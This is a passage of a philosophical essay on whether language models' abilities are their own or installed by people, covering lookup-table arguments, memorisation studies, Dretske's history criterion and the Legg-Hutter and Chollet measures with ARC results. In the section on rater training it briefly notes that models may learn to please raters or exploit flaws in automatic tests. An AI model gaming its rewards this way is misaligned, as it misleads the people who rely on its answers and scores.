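McDermott also questions where the table came from. If an actor secretly answers the judge in the role of Aunt Bertha, that is plainly cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors works one turn ahead, each recording a reply to a different remark the judge might make, and the machine plays the recording that fits. The actors could work two or three turns ahead, or record the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point at which this stops being cheating, and concludes that a table written by people only passes on their replies after a delay.

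But a table could also come from a program. Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does, for instance by replacing a loop with a longer list of separate steps. If there were an intelligent program that talked like Aunt Bertha, this kind of rewriting could gradually turn it into a table covering an hour's conversation. McDermott sees no step at which the program would lose its intelligence, so he thinks the table might be intelligent too.

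This second argument is weaker. If the rewriting works out every reply before the judge arrives, the intelligent work seems to have happened then, and the table only holds the results. McDermott's position also implies that two identical tables could deserve different verdicts if actors wrote one and a program produced the other. Block's accidental machine suggests that they deserve the same verdict. Still, McDermott and Block agree about the case that matters for AI developers. If people worked out the replies and the machine only fetches them, the replies are no evidence that the machine is intelligent.

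### Relaying, storing and computing

It therefore helps to ask, for any particular answer, who worked it out and when:

- A machine relays an answer if someone else works it out after the question arrives, as in the radio and Jones's chess games.
- A machine stores an answer if someone worked it out before the question arrived, and the machine only finds it. Block's lookup machine does this.
- A machine computes an answer if it uses a procedure that also works for questions whose answers nobody has prepared.

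Cutting a machine off from the outside world stops it from relaying answers. An examiner can test whether it stores answers by changing a question so that the prepared answer is no longer correct.

Block mentions an old device that was supposedly a machine but had a person hidden inside, who listened to the questions and produced the answers. This trick has modern equivalents. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by telling them that AI completed users' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in a call centre in the Philippines completed purchases by hand, and the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. If that is true, the workers deserve the credit for whatever skill the app seemed to have.

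The contractors who helped train GPT-3 finished their work before the model went into use and did not see the questions that later users typed. Their work could have left stored answers in the model or helped produce a procedure for computing new ones.

Computing an answer is not enough for intelligence, since even a pocket calculator computes products that nobody has ever written down. A model that computes its answers isn't merely repeating its makers' intelligence, but a critic can still say that its procedures are too simple or too narrow to count as thought.

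An answer can also be partly stored and partly computed. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper recalls from a table learned at school that 7 times 6 is 42, then computes the rest.

### What language models have memorised

Millière and Buckner (2026) say in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally like Block's machine. Models memorise some training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that is not in their training data. The practical question is how many of their correct answers are stored.

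For some small models on well-known exams, the share of stored answers may be large. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked four small models for signs that they had memorised the MATH problems, a standard set of competition questions. Contamination scores ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model used for comparison. The researchers also tested a version of Cobbe's collection that kept the original wording and difficulty but gave the arithmetic operators new meanings, and the contamination score fell to 0.0% for every model.

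The researchers conclude that the models solved a substantial fraction of the original problems from memory. That is plausible, but the scores measure signs of memorised text, and a model that has seen a question before may still work out the answer, as a student might. A contamination score of zero on the altered problems also does not show whether the models could solve them.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested three leading models more directly. It took 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples, and removed examples needed to solve them. In some cases a model still gave the published answer, although nobody could have derived it from what was left. The model might have memorised the answer or guessed it from patterns in better-known languages. The experiment does not distinguish between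 these explanations.

Tests can also suggest memorisation where there is none. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, to pick the original description of a location from four versions, three of them altered. The model chose the first option in 97% of queries, so the researchers put the original in each position in turn and averaged the results. GPT-6 Luna then favoured the original for 47.2% of published descriptions, well above the 25% expected by chance. But it did exactly the same for unpublished descriptions, so it must have been responding to something other than memory of the text. Perhaps the originals read more naturally. Without the unpublished descriptions, the result would have looked like good evidence of memorisation.

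This is a reason to be careful with other tests that compare models only with chance. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models can fill in missing answer options from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, far more often than chance would predict. In many cases, the models had probably seen the question before, especially if the missing option is an arbitrary wrong answer. But a model that understands the question could sometimes guess an option it has never seen.

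New problems avoid much of this difficulty. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes research into why training can raise a model's score on a familiar exam even when the rewards are random or wrong. Such rewards cannot teach a model which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something it already had. The researchers found signs that the model Qwen2.5 had trained on the exam questions. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced lasting gains. This suggests that the model could improve at computing answers as well as at retrieving old ones, but that it needed correct rewards to get better at computing.

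*Probe with Participation Trophies* sensibly counts a model as generalising when it applies a familiar arithmetic procedure to a new problem, even if it has seen many similar problems.

Chess allows a more gradual test, because positions range from standard openings analysed for centuries to ones that have never occurred in a game. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models across this range and found that every one played worse as there were fewer relevant earlier examples. A complete lookup table would play equally well in every position, and a partial one would fail wherever it had no entry. The decline shows that the models depend on what they have seen, but it does not by itself show that they only store moves, because human players also do better in familiar positions.

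Some researchers look inside the models instead. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) identified and removed components of the weights that a model uses only for narrow sets of inputs. The edited models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but they could still find facts in a passage they were given, and their general logical reasoning held up. So at least some of a model's reasoning does not depend on the components that store particular facts, though arithmetic apparently does, much as long multiplication depends on the times tables.

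Memorisation and reasoning can overlap within a model. The models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained on data that contained some wrong answers, which they memorised. But the part of the network that solved problems correctly appeared to lie inside the larger part that produced the memorised answers, and it kept working even when the final answer was wrong. A model that memorised the wrong answer of 11 to Cobbe's soda problem might still compute the correct answer, 14, before giving 11.

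Language models therefore do some of both, and the balance varies with the model and the question. The charge that a model only repeats its makers' answers is fair for an exam result if the questions were in the training data, but much less plausible for a proof that nobody had written. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, warns of a "mimicry trap", in which people admit a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation because they have already decided the performer cannot be intelligent. His examples include the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. To avoid the trap, a critic has to say what result would count against the charge of copying, such as success on new questions.

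More careful critics say that models interpolate, meaning they do well on problems close to their training examples and poorly on problems far from them. Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse, which supports this view. But "close" is hard to define for language. A reply on Leiter Reports points out that text can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input may count as lying outside the examples. Another reader there thinks models only interpolate, but adds that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. A model that interpolates still computes its answer to a new problem, and nobody worked out that answer in advance, even if people supplied the examples on either side of it.

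## Intelligence as the product of a system's own learning

A pocket calculator computes its answers using a procedure that engineers built into it. Some philosophers think this is why it isn't intelligent. They hold that behaviour is intelligent only if it arose in the right way from the system's own learning. This view, the history criterion, is the best philosophical support for P1, which requires a system's gains in ability to come from the system itself. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued for the history criterion in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) and concluded that intelligence cannot be artificial.

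### Dretske's argument

Dretske's case rests on four claims:

- Behaviour is intelligent only if the agent's thoughts explain it, because of what those thoughts are about.
- In a device that a designer has wired, the designer's thoughts do the explaining.
- Learning, and nothing else, can make a system's own internal states explain its behaviour because of what they are about.
- Nothing artificial is a product of learning.

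If all four are true, no artificial system has any intelligence at all. According to a reader's notes on the paper (jzhao.xyz's *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*), Dretske compares intelligence in this sense to money, which everyone has some of, rather than to wealth, which only people with more than the average have.

Thinking and behaving well are not enough for intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024), Dretske adds that the thinking must, "sometimes at least", explain the doing. A patient who kicks a doctor in revenge for an injection acts on a thought. If the leg jerks because the doctor taps the patient's knee, the patient may be having the same vengeful thought, but that thought does not explain the movement. The explanation must also depend on what the thought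 is about. Dretske gives the contrasting example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word for love. The glass would have broken at that pitch whatever the word meant.

The claim about designers comes from Dretske's account of a thermostat. As the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. Grzankowski distinguishes why the boiler came on just now from why a bending strip turns on a boiler at all. The boiler came on because the cold bent the strip, but the strip has that effect because an engineer connected it to the boiler, knowing that the bend indicates cold. So what the strip indicates helps explain the boiler's behaviour, but only through the engineer's knowledge. Grzankowski thinks the same is true of a conventional computer, in which a string of bits means "load this address" because designers arranged for it to have that effect.

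Dretske had another reason for not counting the designer's thoughts. Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes an essay in which he compares a theory of the mind to a recipe. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't explain what candy is, even if it makes "one person's candy out of another person's candy". Similarly, a theory of what makes something think can't include somebody else's thoughts. This is a sensible rule for explanations, and it still allows for thinking machines, as long as the designer's opinion of a machine isn't what makes it think.

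In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) explains Dretske's conditions using the example of a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the pellets taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, the bird would not have developed the habit. Dretske concludes that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and pecks because it thinks so. He contrasts the bird with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season, but no individual plant learned to use it.

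The claim that nothing artificial is a product of learning is much weaker than the others. Butlin finds it surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks in a book five years earlier. Dretske had also taken a milder position in a letter that Dennett quotes in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), allowing that people could create an artefact that acquired meaning of its own, "but not one that (at the moment of creation, as it were) had it". If "artificial" means that a designer fixed every connection, the claim is true by definition, but then it doesn't apply to a neural network. Without this claim, the argument rules out intelligence only in systems whose abilities were built in rather than learned.

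Dretske's standard may not exclude every system whose designers installed its internal states. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes a system acquiring a new internal state from a state acquiring a meaning. Designers could install states that are "destined" to become meaningful once the machine meets the world. For example, they might give a robot a stair detector and a tendency to stop when it fires. A few falls could then teach the robot to rely on the detector because it indicates stairs. The designers would have predicted all of this, yet by Dretske's standard the robot would have begun to think about stairs.

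### What kind of learning counts

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, drew a contrast that seems to support the history criterion. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, repeating the same motions until he can do them in his sleep. Map-reading can't become automatic in this way and takes training, which develops the soldier's own judgement. Someone who reads maps intelligently is still learning from each attempt, watching for mistakes, correcting them and building on what works.

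But other people provide both drill and training. Ryle even counts readiness to learn from other people's examples as a mark of skill. Drill is unintelligent because it produces copies of one performance, and it would do so even if the recruit had drilled himself.

Ryle also disagreed with Dretske about where to look for intelligence. He held that when we call people clever or careful, we are describing what they do, not hidden events that cause it. A careful act differs from an absent-minded one in what else we can expect of the person. On this view, an examiner can judge a model by what it does when a familiar problem changes, without knowing the model's history. Ryle's remark about still learning does raise the separate question of whether a model must go on learning after its release.

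In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, Salay objects more directly to machine learning. She distinguishes adaptation, which changes a species over generations, from intelligence, which an individual develops during its life. A cockroach that switches foods in a shortage is using an evolved backup strategy. An intelligent individual can work out a response to something new, and can represent things that aren't present and take them into account.

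Salay's best example is an experiment with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee chose between two plates of sweets, and the experimenters gave the chosen plate to another chimpanzee and the remaining one to the chooser. The animals kept choosing the larger pile and losing it. But when lids hid the sweets and showed only their number, Sheba, a chimpanzee who knew some numerals, consistently chose the smaller number and got more sweets. Salay takes this as evidence that representation makes intelligent choice possible. The gain also depended on human teaching, since Sheba did not invent the numerals.

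Salay argues that an image classifier can't learn in this way. It responds to pixels, and only the people looking at its results see that it has separated cats from dogs. It might learn that smoke goes with fire, but a child learning the word "ball" has to follow many different situations as they unfold. Salay thinks this requires sustained contact with objects, which the classifier never has.

Salay was writing in about 2020, mainly about image classifiers, and expected such systems to have little success with complex situations. Language models have since learned to use words sensibly in a huge range of contexts, and to use mathematical symbols well enough to prove open conjectures. Salay could reply that they still don't know what the symbols mean. But the point about pixels is not a good reason for saying so, because the cells in a human eye respond to light, not to cats. Salay says that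 perception belongs to the whole animal rather than to its parts, but a defender of the classifier could say the same about the whole network.

Salay's point about contact is better. A classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives, so it can't learn what its answers lead to. She leaves open the possibility that a machine could interact with objects directly. She objects to a kind of learning, regardless of who built or taught the learner.

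### Learning or installation?

By the history criterion, a model's abilities are therefore its own only if training is learning and not just a slow way of wiring a machine.

A dog learns to sit when its owner raises a hand. The owner chose the signal, the behaviour and the treats, but didn't connect anything in the dog's brain and doesn't know which brain state registers a raised hand. That state came to cause sitting because it occurred when the hand was raised, and sitting then brought treats. So the dog sits because it recognises the signal, which by Dretske's standard makes this learning, even though the owner intended the result.

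An expert system, by contrast, applies rules collected from human specialists. For example, a programmer might write a rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, because a doctor knew that those symptoms go with the disease. The program may be more useful than the dog, but people installed its rules, and it learned none of them from how its own diagnoses turned out.

A network that developers train on human ratings resembles the dog more than the expert system. Neither the contractors who ranked GPT-3's answers nor the engineers chose which internal connections training strengthened, or knew what those connections indicated. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to artificial selection, and argues that a configuration of weights gets its function by helping to reduce the model's errors. On this view, the function comes from what happened in training,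 even though people arranged the training.

Human ratings affect what the network learns. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. As Grzankowski recounts, investigators found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues from people. Hans had learned something by himself, but it wasn't arithmetic. Similarly, a model that people reward for convincing answers may learn what convinces people. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a language model's training history to determine what counts as success for it. If human reviewers set that standard without checking the facts, success may just mean winning their approval.

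The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more hopeful. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they suggest that this further training can give a model the function of matching its words to the world, because people are in effect asking it to do so. This is reasonable if the raters know the subject, but a careless rater might reward an answer that is fluent but wrong.

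An automatic test removes that weakness by changing what the model has to get right. When DeepSeek's program marked answers against a key, a wrong answer scored nothing, however appealing it was. People set the test, but the model still did its own learning, just as the bird did without deciding that red pellets would taste good. However, a model may learn to exploit a flaw in the test.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its guesses with correct labels. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pandas, and training connected it to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet thus satisfies Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin proposes that an agent must learn to do things because of what they lead to.

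His main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. DQN estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, then corrects the estimate in proportion to the error

$$R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose opening a door gives no immediate reward and DQN currently estimates its value at 0, but estimates the value of the best move in the next room at 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is 9, so DQN raises its estimate for opening the door without a human specifying that doors are worth opening.

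Butlin's distinction concerns agency, and a critic could call something intelligent without calling it an agent. Still, the distinction is useful for language models because their training includes both kinds of learning. In pretraining, the model's guess at a word has no effect on what it sees next, and Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. In DeepSeek's practice sessions, each word the model wrote became part of what it read next, and the score came at the end. The algorithm therefore reinforced words based on what they led to, which is what Butlin requires for agency.

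Imitation is one of the less independent ways to learn. Butlin considers a system that learns to copy a skilled player's moves. The moves are good because of their later effects, but only the player's learning took those effects into account. The system gets the benefit of that learning through its data. Similarly, when GPT-3 learned from the contractors' written answers, the contractors' reasons made those answers worth copying. The charge that humans installed the system's intelligence is most plausible for this part of training.

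Even a model that only predicts can develop something its designers did not supply. Grzankowski discusses two experiments in which researchers looked inside small models. In one, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model correctly chose "Mary" by finding the names, discarding the one that appeared twice and writing the other. Grzankowski doesn't think this shows any grasp of giving.

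The other model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or picture of the board. Researchers nevertheless found internal patterns that matched the positions of the pieces. When they altered a pattern to match a change to one square, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position. Grzankowski concludes that if the model uses these patterns because of what they represent, the model shows "a real spark of intelligence" by Dretske's standard. He leaves open what they represent, since the model has never encountered a physical board.

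The history criterion therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. It requires that a system's abilities come from its own learning, but it allows people to provide the lessons, the rewards and the tests. If P1 means this, C1 doesn't follow even if P2 is entirely true. To reach C1, a critic would need to require learning without human judgement, and Dretske's account of the bird doesn't support that requirement.

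A critic might reply that designers choose the algorithm, data and rewards to get the behaviour they want, so the machine only carries out their intentions. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes a similar view, in which a Mars rover's actions extend the agency of its designers, even when those actions surprise them. But the dog's owner also got the behaviour he wanted. Berkich discusses the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued that computers can't act because they lack a first-person point of view. Baker later wrote that being made for a purpose does not make an artefact deficient. Her objection to computers was that they lacked this point of view, so it would apply equally to a computer that nobody had made.

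### Swampman

The best-known objection to any history criterion comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1987 he imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. This "Swampman" has learned nothing, so by the history criterion its first article is not intelligent work, even if Davidson would have written the same words.

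Butlin accepts a similar result: Swampman would not be an agent at first, but would become one as it began to learn. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, having never met them. That is fairly convincing as a claim about what Swampman's thoughts are about, since nothing connects the word "Paris" to the city when Swampman says it. It is harder to believe that Swampman couldn't reason well about a new puzzle. Block's accidental lookup machine also lacked a past, but it was unintelligent because its processing was so simple.

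No language model is a Swampman, since all of them have a training history. But developers copy a finished model's weights onto many computers, and most of those copies never went through training. A defender of the history criterion should probably say that the history passes to the copies, because developers copied the weights to reproduce what the original had learned. Otherwise the same answer could be intelligent on one computer and not on another. This concession weakens any objection to installation as such, because it lets the copies keep whatever intelligence the original had, even though engineers installed their weights.

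### Inborn abilities and borrowed meaning

People and animals can also do things they never learned. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account gives no meaning to inborn states of this kind. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are any inborn concepts or beliefs. He wanted thoughts to explain behaviour that an individual acquires during its life.

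Dretske's position is easier to defend for the cuckoo, which presumably has no idea what it is doing, than for people, whose learning starts from inborn abilities. It also has an advantage over theories that rely on evolution alone. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people care about iPads, which had no part in human evolution. But Dennett asks why learning should be special. If trial and error can give a state its meaning within one life, natural selection could do the same over the life of a species by keeping the variants that work. Butlin mentions a possible answer, that without a learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. This shows that some further requirement is necessary, but not that it has to be individual learning.

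Fodor also doubted that anyone could say when learning ends and a state's meaning becomes fixed. Animal learning has no clear endpoint, but AI developers can stop adjusting a model's weights at a definite moment. Butlin thinks that a system remains an agent after that moment, because its earlier learning still explains what it does.

Dennett's broader objection is that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed too. His first example is an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Such machines can't distinguish a quarter from the quarter-balboa, a coin Panama once minted. If a soft-drink company moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the state it enters when it accepts a coin now means "quarter-balboa" instead of "quarter", even though nothing inside the machine has changed. An American quarter would then trigger that state by mistake. Philosophers call this derived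 meaning, because it depends on the purposes of the machine's users. Dretske and Fodor held that human thoughts have original meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes.

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots, and it may adopt projects that its owner would have hated. If artefacts can have only derived meaning, the robot merely seems to plan and decide. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as "survival machines" for their genes, and Dennett argues that if the robot's meaning is derived because of what the robot is for, then so is ours. He accepts this conclusion and denies that there is any deeper kind of meaning.

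Unlike the sleeper, genes have no thoughts, and Dennett admits that natural selection has no foresight or purpose. A defender of original meaning can therefore say that humans had nobody to borrow meaning from. But then human thoughts got their meaning from a mindless process that kept what worked, and such a process can evidently produce intelligence. The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights is also mindless and keeps what works. People start it, supply its data and decide when it has succeeded. A critic who thinks this involvement undermines the result has to explain how it could take away meaning that the same process would have produced without people.

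## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A critic can accept that an intelligent system may learn from people and still object that present AI systems may need too much help. Every child needs teaching, but if one child needs a thousand lessons to learn what another learns in two, most people would call the second child more intelligent. Two mathematical definitions of intelligence differ on whether the amount of help matters.

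### Success in every environment

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what these definitions have in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The environment also gives the agent a reward that indicates how well it is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

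The formula adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of adopting the simplest explanation of the evidence. Agents that follow this principle will tend to do well in simple environments.

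Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. A crude program that remembers which actions brought rewards would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

Under this formula, an agent gets the same score for the same rewards whether engineers wrote its rules, contractors labelled its examples or it taught itself. Legg and Hutter would call even Block's lookup machine, an enormous table of prepared answers, intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments. This is the purest form of the performance criterion, and it makes P1 false.

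In their commentary, they write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. But in their formula, speed of learning affects the score only because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. Time an agent spent learning before the test began does not lower its score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it difficult to turn the definition into a practical test.

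### Buying skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that AI researchers focused too much on skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system as much skill at a known task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data.

He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and makes the move stored with it. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything unfamiliar. OpenAI Five, a real example, trained on 45,000 years' worth of the game Dota 2 and beat top players. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways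 to win within days.

Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The engineer is intelligent because they could have solved many other puzzles. With people, we can usually infer the process from the product. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn other things. But a chess program may have acquired its skill in a way that would be useless for anything else.

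Chollet, like Block, accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent, so this does not support P1. He objects to calling a machine intelligent on the basis of a skill without asking how much data and built-in knowledge went into it.

Chollet also proposes a stricter way to test machines. Researchers usually test a program on examples that were not in its training data, and he calls success at this system-centric generalisation. But a program can pass such a test because its developer had seen similar examples and built in a method for them. In the 1960s, a program named ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had already worked out how to solve such puzzles, so in Chollet's view the programmer had really taken the test. He therefore wants to measure developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its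 developer has encountered.

Chollet remarks that the two kinds of generalisation coincide if the developer counts as part of the system. This is useful to anyone who thinks the intelligent thing is the company and its model together. ANALOGY and its programmer, taken as one system, had met the puzzles before. Counting developers would also make P2 irrelevant, since human judgement would be one of the system's own resources. But it would not show whether the model is intelligent by itself. A problem new to both the model and its developer is better evidence about that, because the developer can't have supplied the answer.

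### A formula for learning efficiently

In Chollet's definition, intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, at tasks that involve uncertainty. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is:

$$I=\underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task. The average covers a chosen range of tasks, such as those that people can learn.
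- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the person doing the measuring places on it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning the situations and feedback from which the system learns, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if one starts from the untrained system and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right.
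- $P$ is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant and new information that the system received during training, again relative to the size of the solution.

These shares depend on the lengths of programs. Let $H(S)$ be the length of the shortest program $S$ that solves the task, and $H(S|I_0)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of the untrained system $I_0$. Then

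$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S|I_0)}{H(S)}$$

If the solution takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 900 with the system's help, $P$ is 0.1. Experience, $E$, is measured similarly, by adding up how much the new data at each step of training could shorten the remaining work for an ideal learner. If a slow learner fails to absorb some information, that information counts again the next time it appears, so $E$ can exceed 1.

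Only information relevant to the skill being learned counts. If a system knows a great deal about French cookery, that knowledge hardly counts against it when it learns a card game.

### Two programs and one game

Suppose two programs learn a new game, and each ends up winning 90% of the available points. One needed 10,000 prepared examples, and the other needed 20.

If the two programs studied the examples before the test, they score equally on this game under Legg and Hutter's formula, since $V$ is 0.9 for both. But suppose they have to learn while playing. The game has 20,000 rounds, each round supplies one example, and a program wins nothing until it has finished learning. The fast program then gets $0.9\times19{,}980/20{,}000\approx0.90$, and the slow one gets $0.9\times10{,}000/20{,}000=0.45$. If the game lasts a million rounds, the slow program gets about 0.89, nearly as much as the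 fast one. The fast program may also score higher on the other games in the sum, if it learns them just as quickly.

We need some made-up but reasonable values for Chollet's formula. Let $\omega$ be 1 and $\theta$ be 0.9, and let each program have one curriculum that always works. Both programs start with a tenth of the solution, so $P$ is 0.1. The fast program's 20 examples provide another 40%, which leaves half for it to work out. The slow program's 10,000 examples cover most of what can happen in the game, so its $GD$ is only 0.2. It also needed many repetitions, which raise its $E$ to 3.9.

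$$I_{\text{fast}}=0.9\times\frac{0.5}{0.1+0.4}=0.9\qquad I_{\text{slow}}=0.9\times\frac{0.2}{0.1+3.9}=0.045$$

The fast program scores 20 times as high. But suppose it needed so few examples because its developers had programmed in most of the rules, using their own knowledge in place of data. Then $P$ might be 0.9, with $E$ and $GD$ both at 0.05, and its score would fall to about 0.047, roughly the same as the slow program's.

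Chollet's formula gives P1 no more support than Legg and Hutter's. $E$ is the same whether a teacher chose the 20 examples or the program came across them by itself, and Chollet says that a better curriculum makes a learner show more intelligence. A system could therefore learn everything from people and still score highly, provided it needed few lessons. OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against itself, and it would score badly because it needed so much play. P1 would favour the self-taught system. Chollet's account does support the critic's moderate complaint that a system had too much help. To assess that complaint, we need to measure how much help the system had.

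### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

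The tasks contain no words or pictures of real things. From birth or soon after, people know that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and the tasks are supposed to require nothing else. This restriction is meant to give humans and machines the same $P$. The small number of examples limits $E$.

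Several precautions stop developers from preparing for particular tasks. No task in the evaluation set repeats one from the training set. Chollet made most of the tasks by hand, because developers might be able to reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He also kept some of the tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report the best scores only on unpublished sets of tasks. In the annual competition, the systems run without internet access, so nobody can help them during the test.

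People find the tasks fairly easy. Two people who tried the original secret set scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, puts machines' scores below 20% until 2024. After an OpenAI model did much better, a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. At least two members of the public had solved each of its tasks. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%, and by December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests.

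The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number needed by people playing for the first time, so a system that tries everything until something works will score badly even if it finishes every game. Because each action is a chance to learn something about the game, the score roughly measures how much experience the player needs.

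At the launch, the best model scored 0.51%. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but this required a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The table gives the best score for each family of models, mostly from ARC Prize's published results.

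| Date | Models | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
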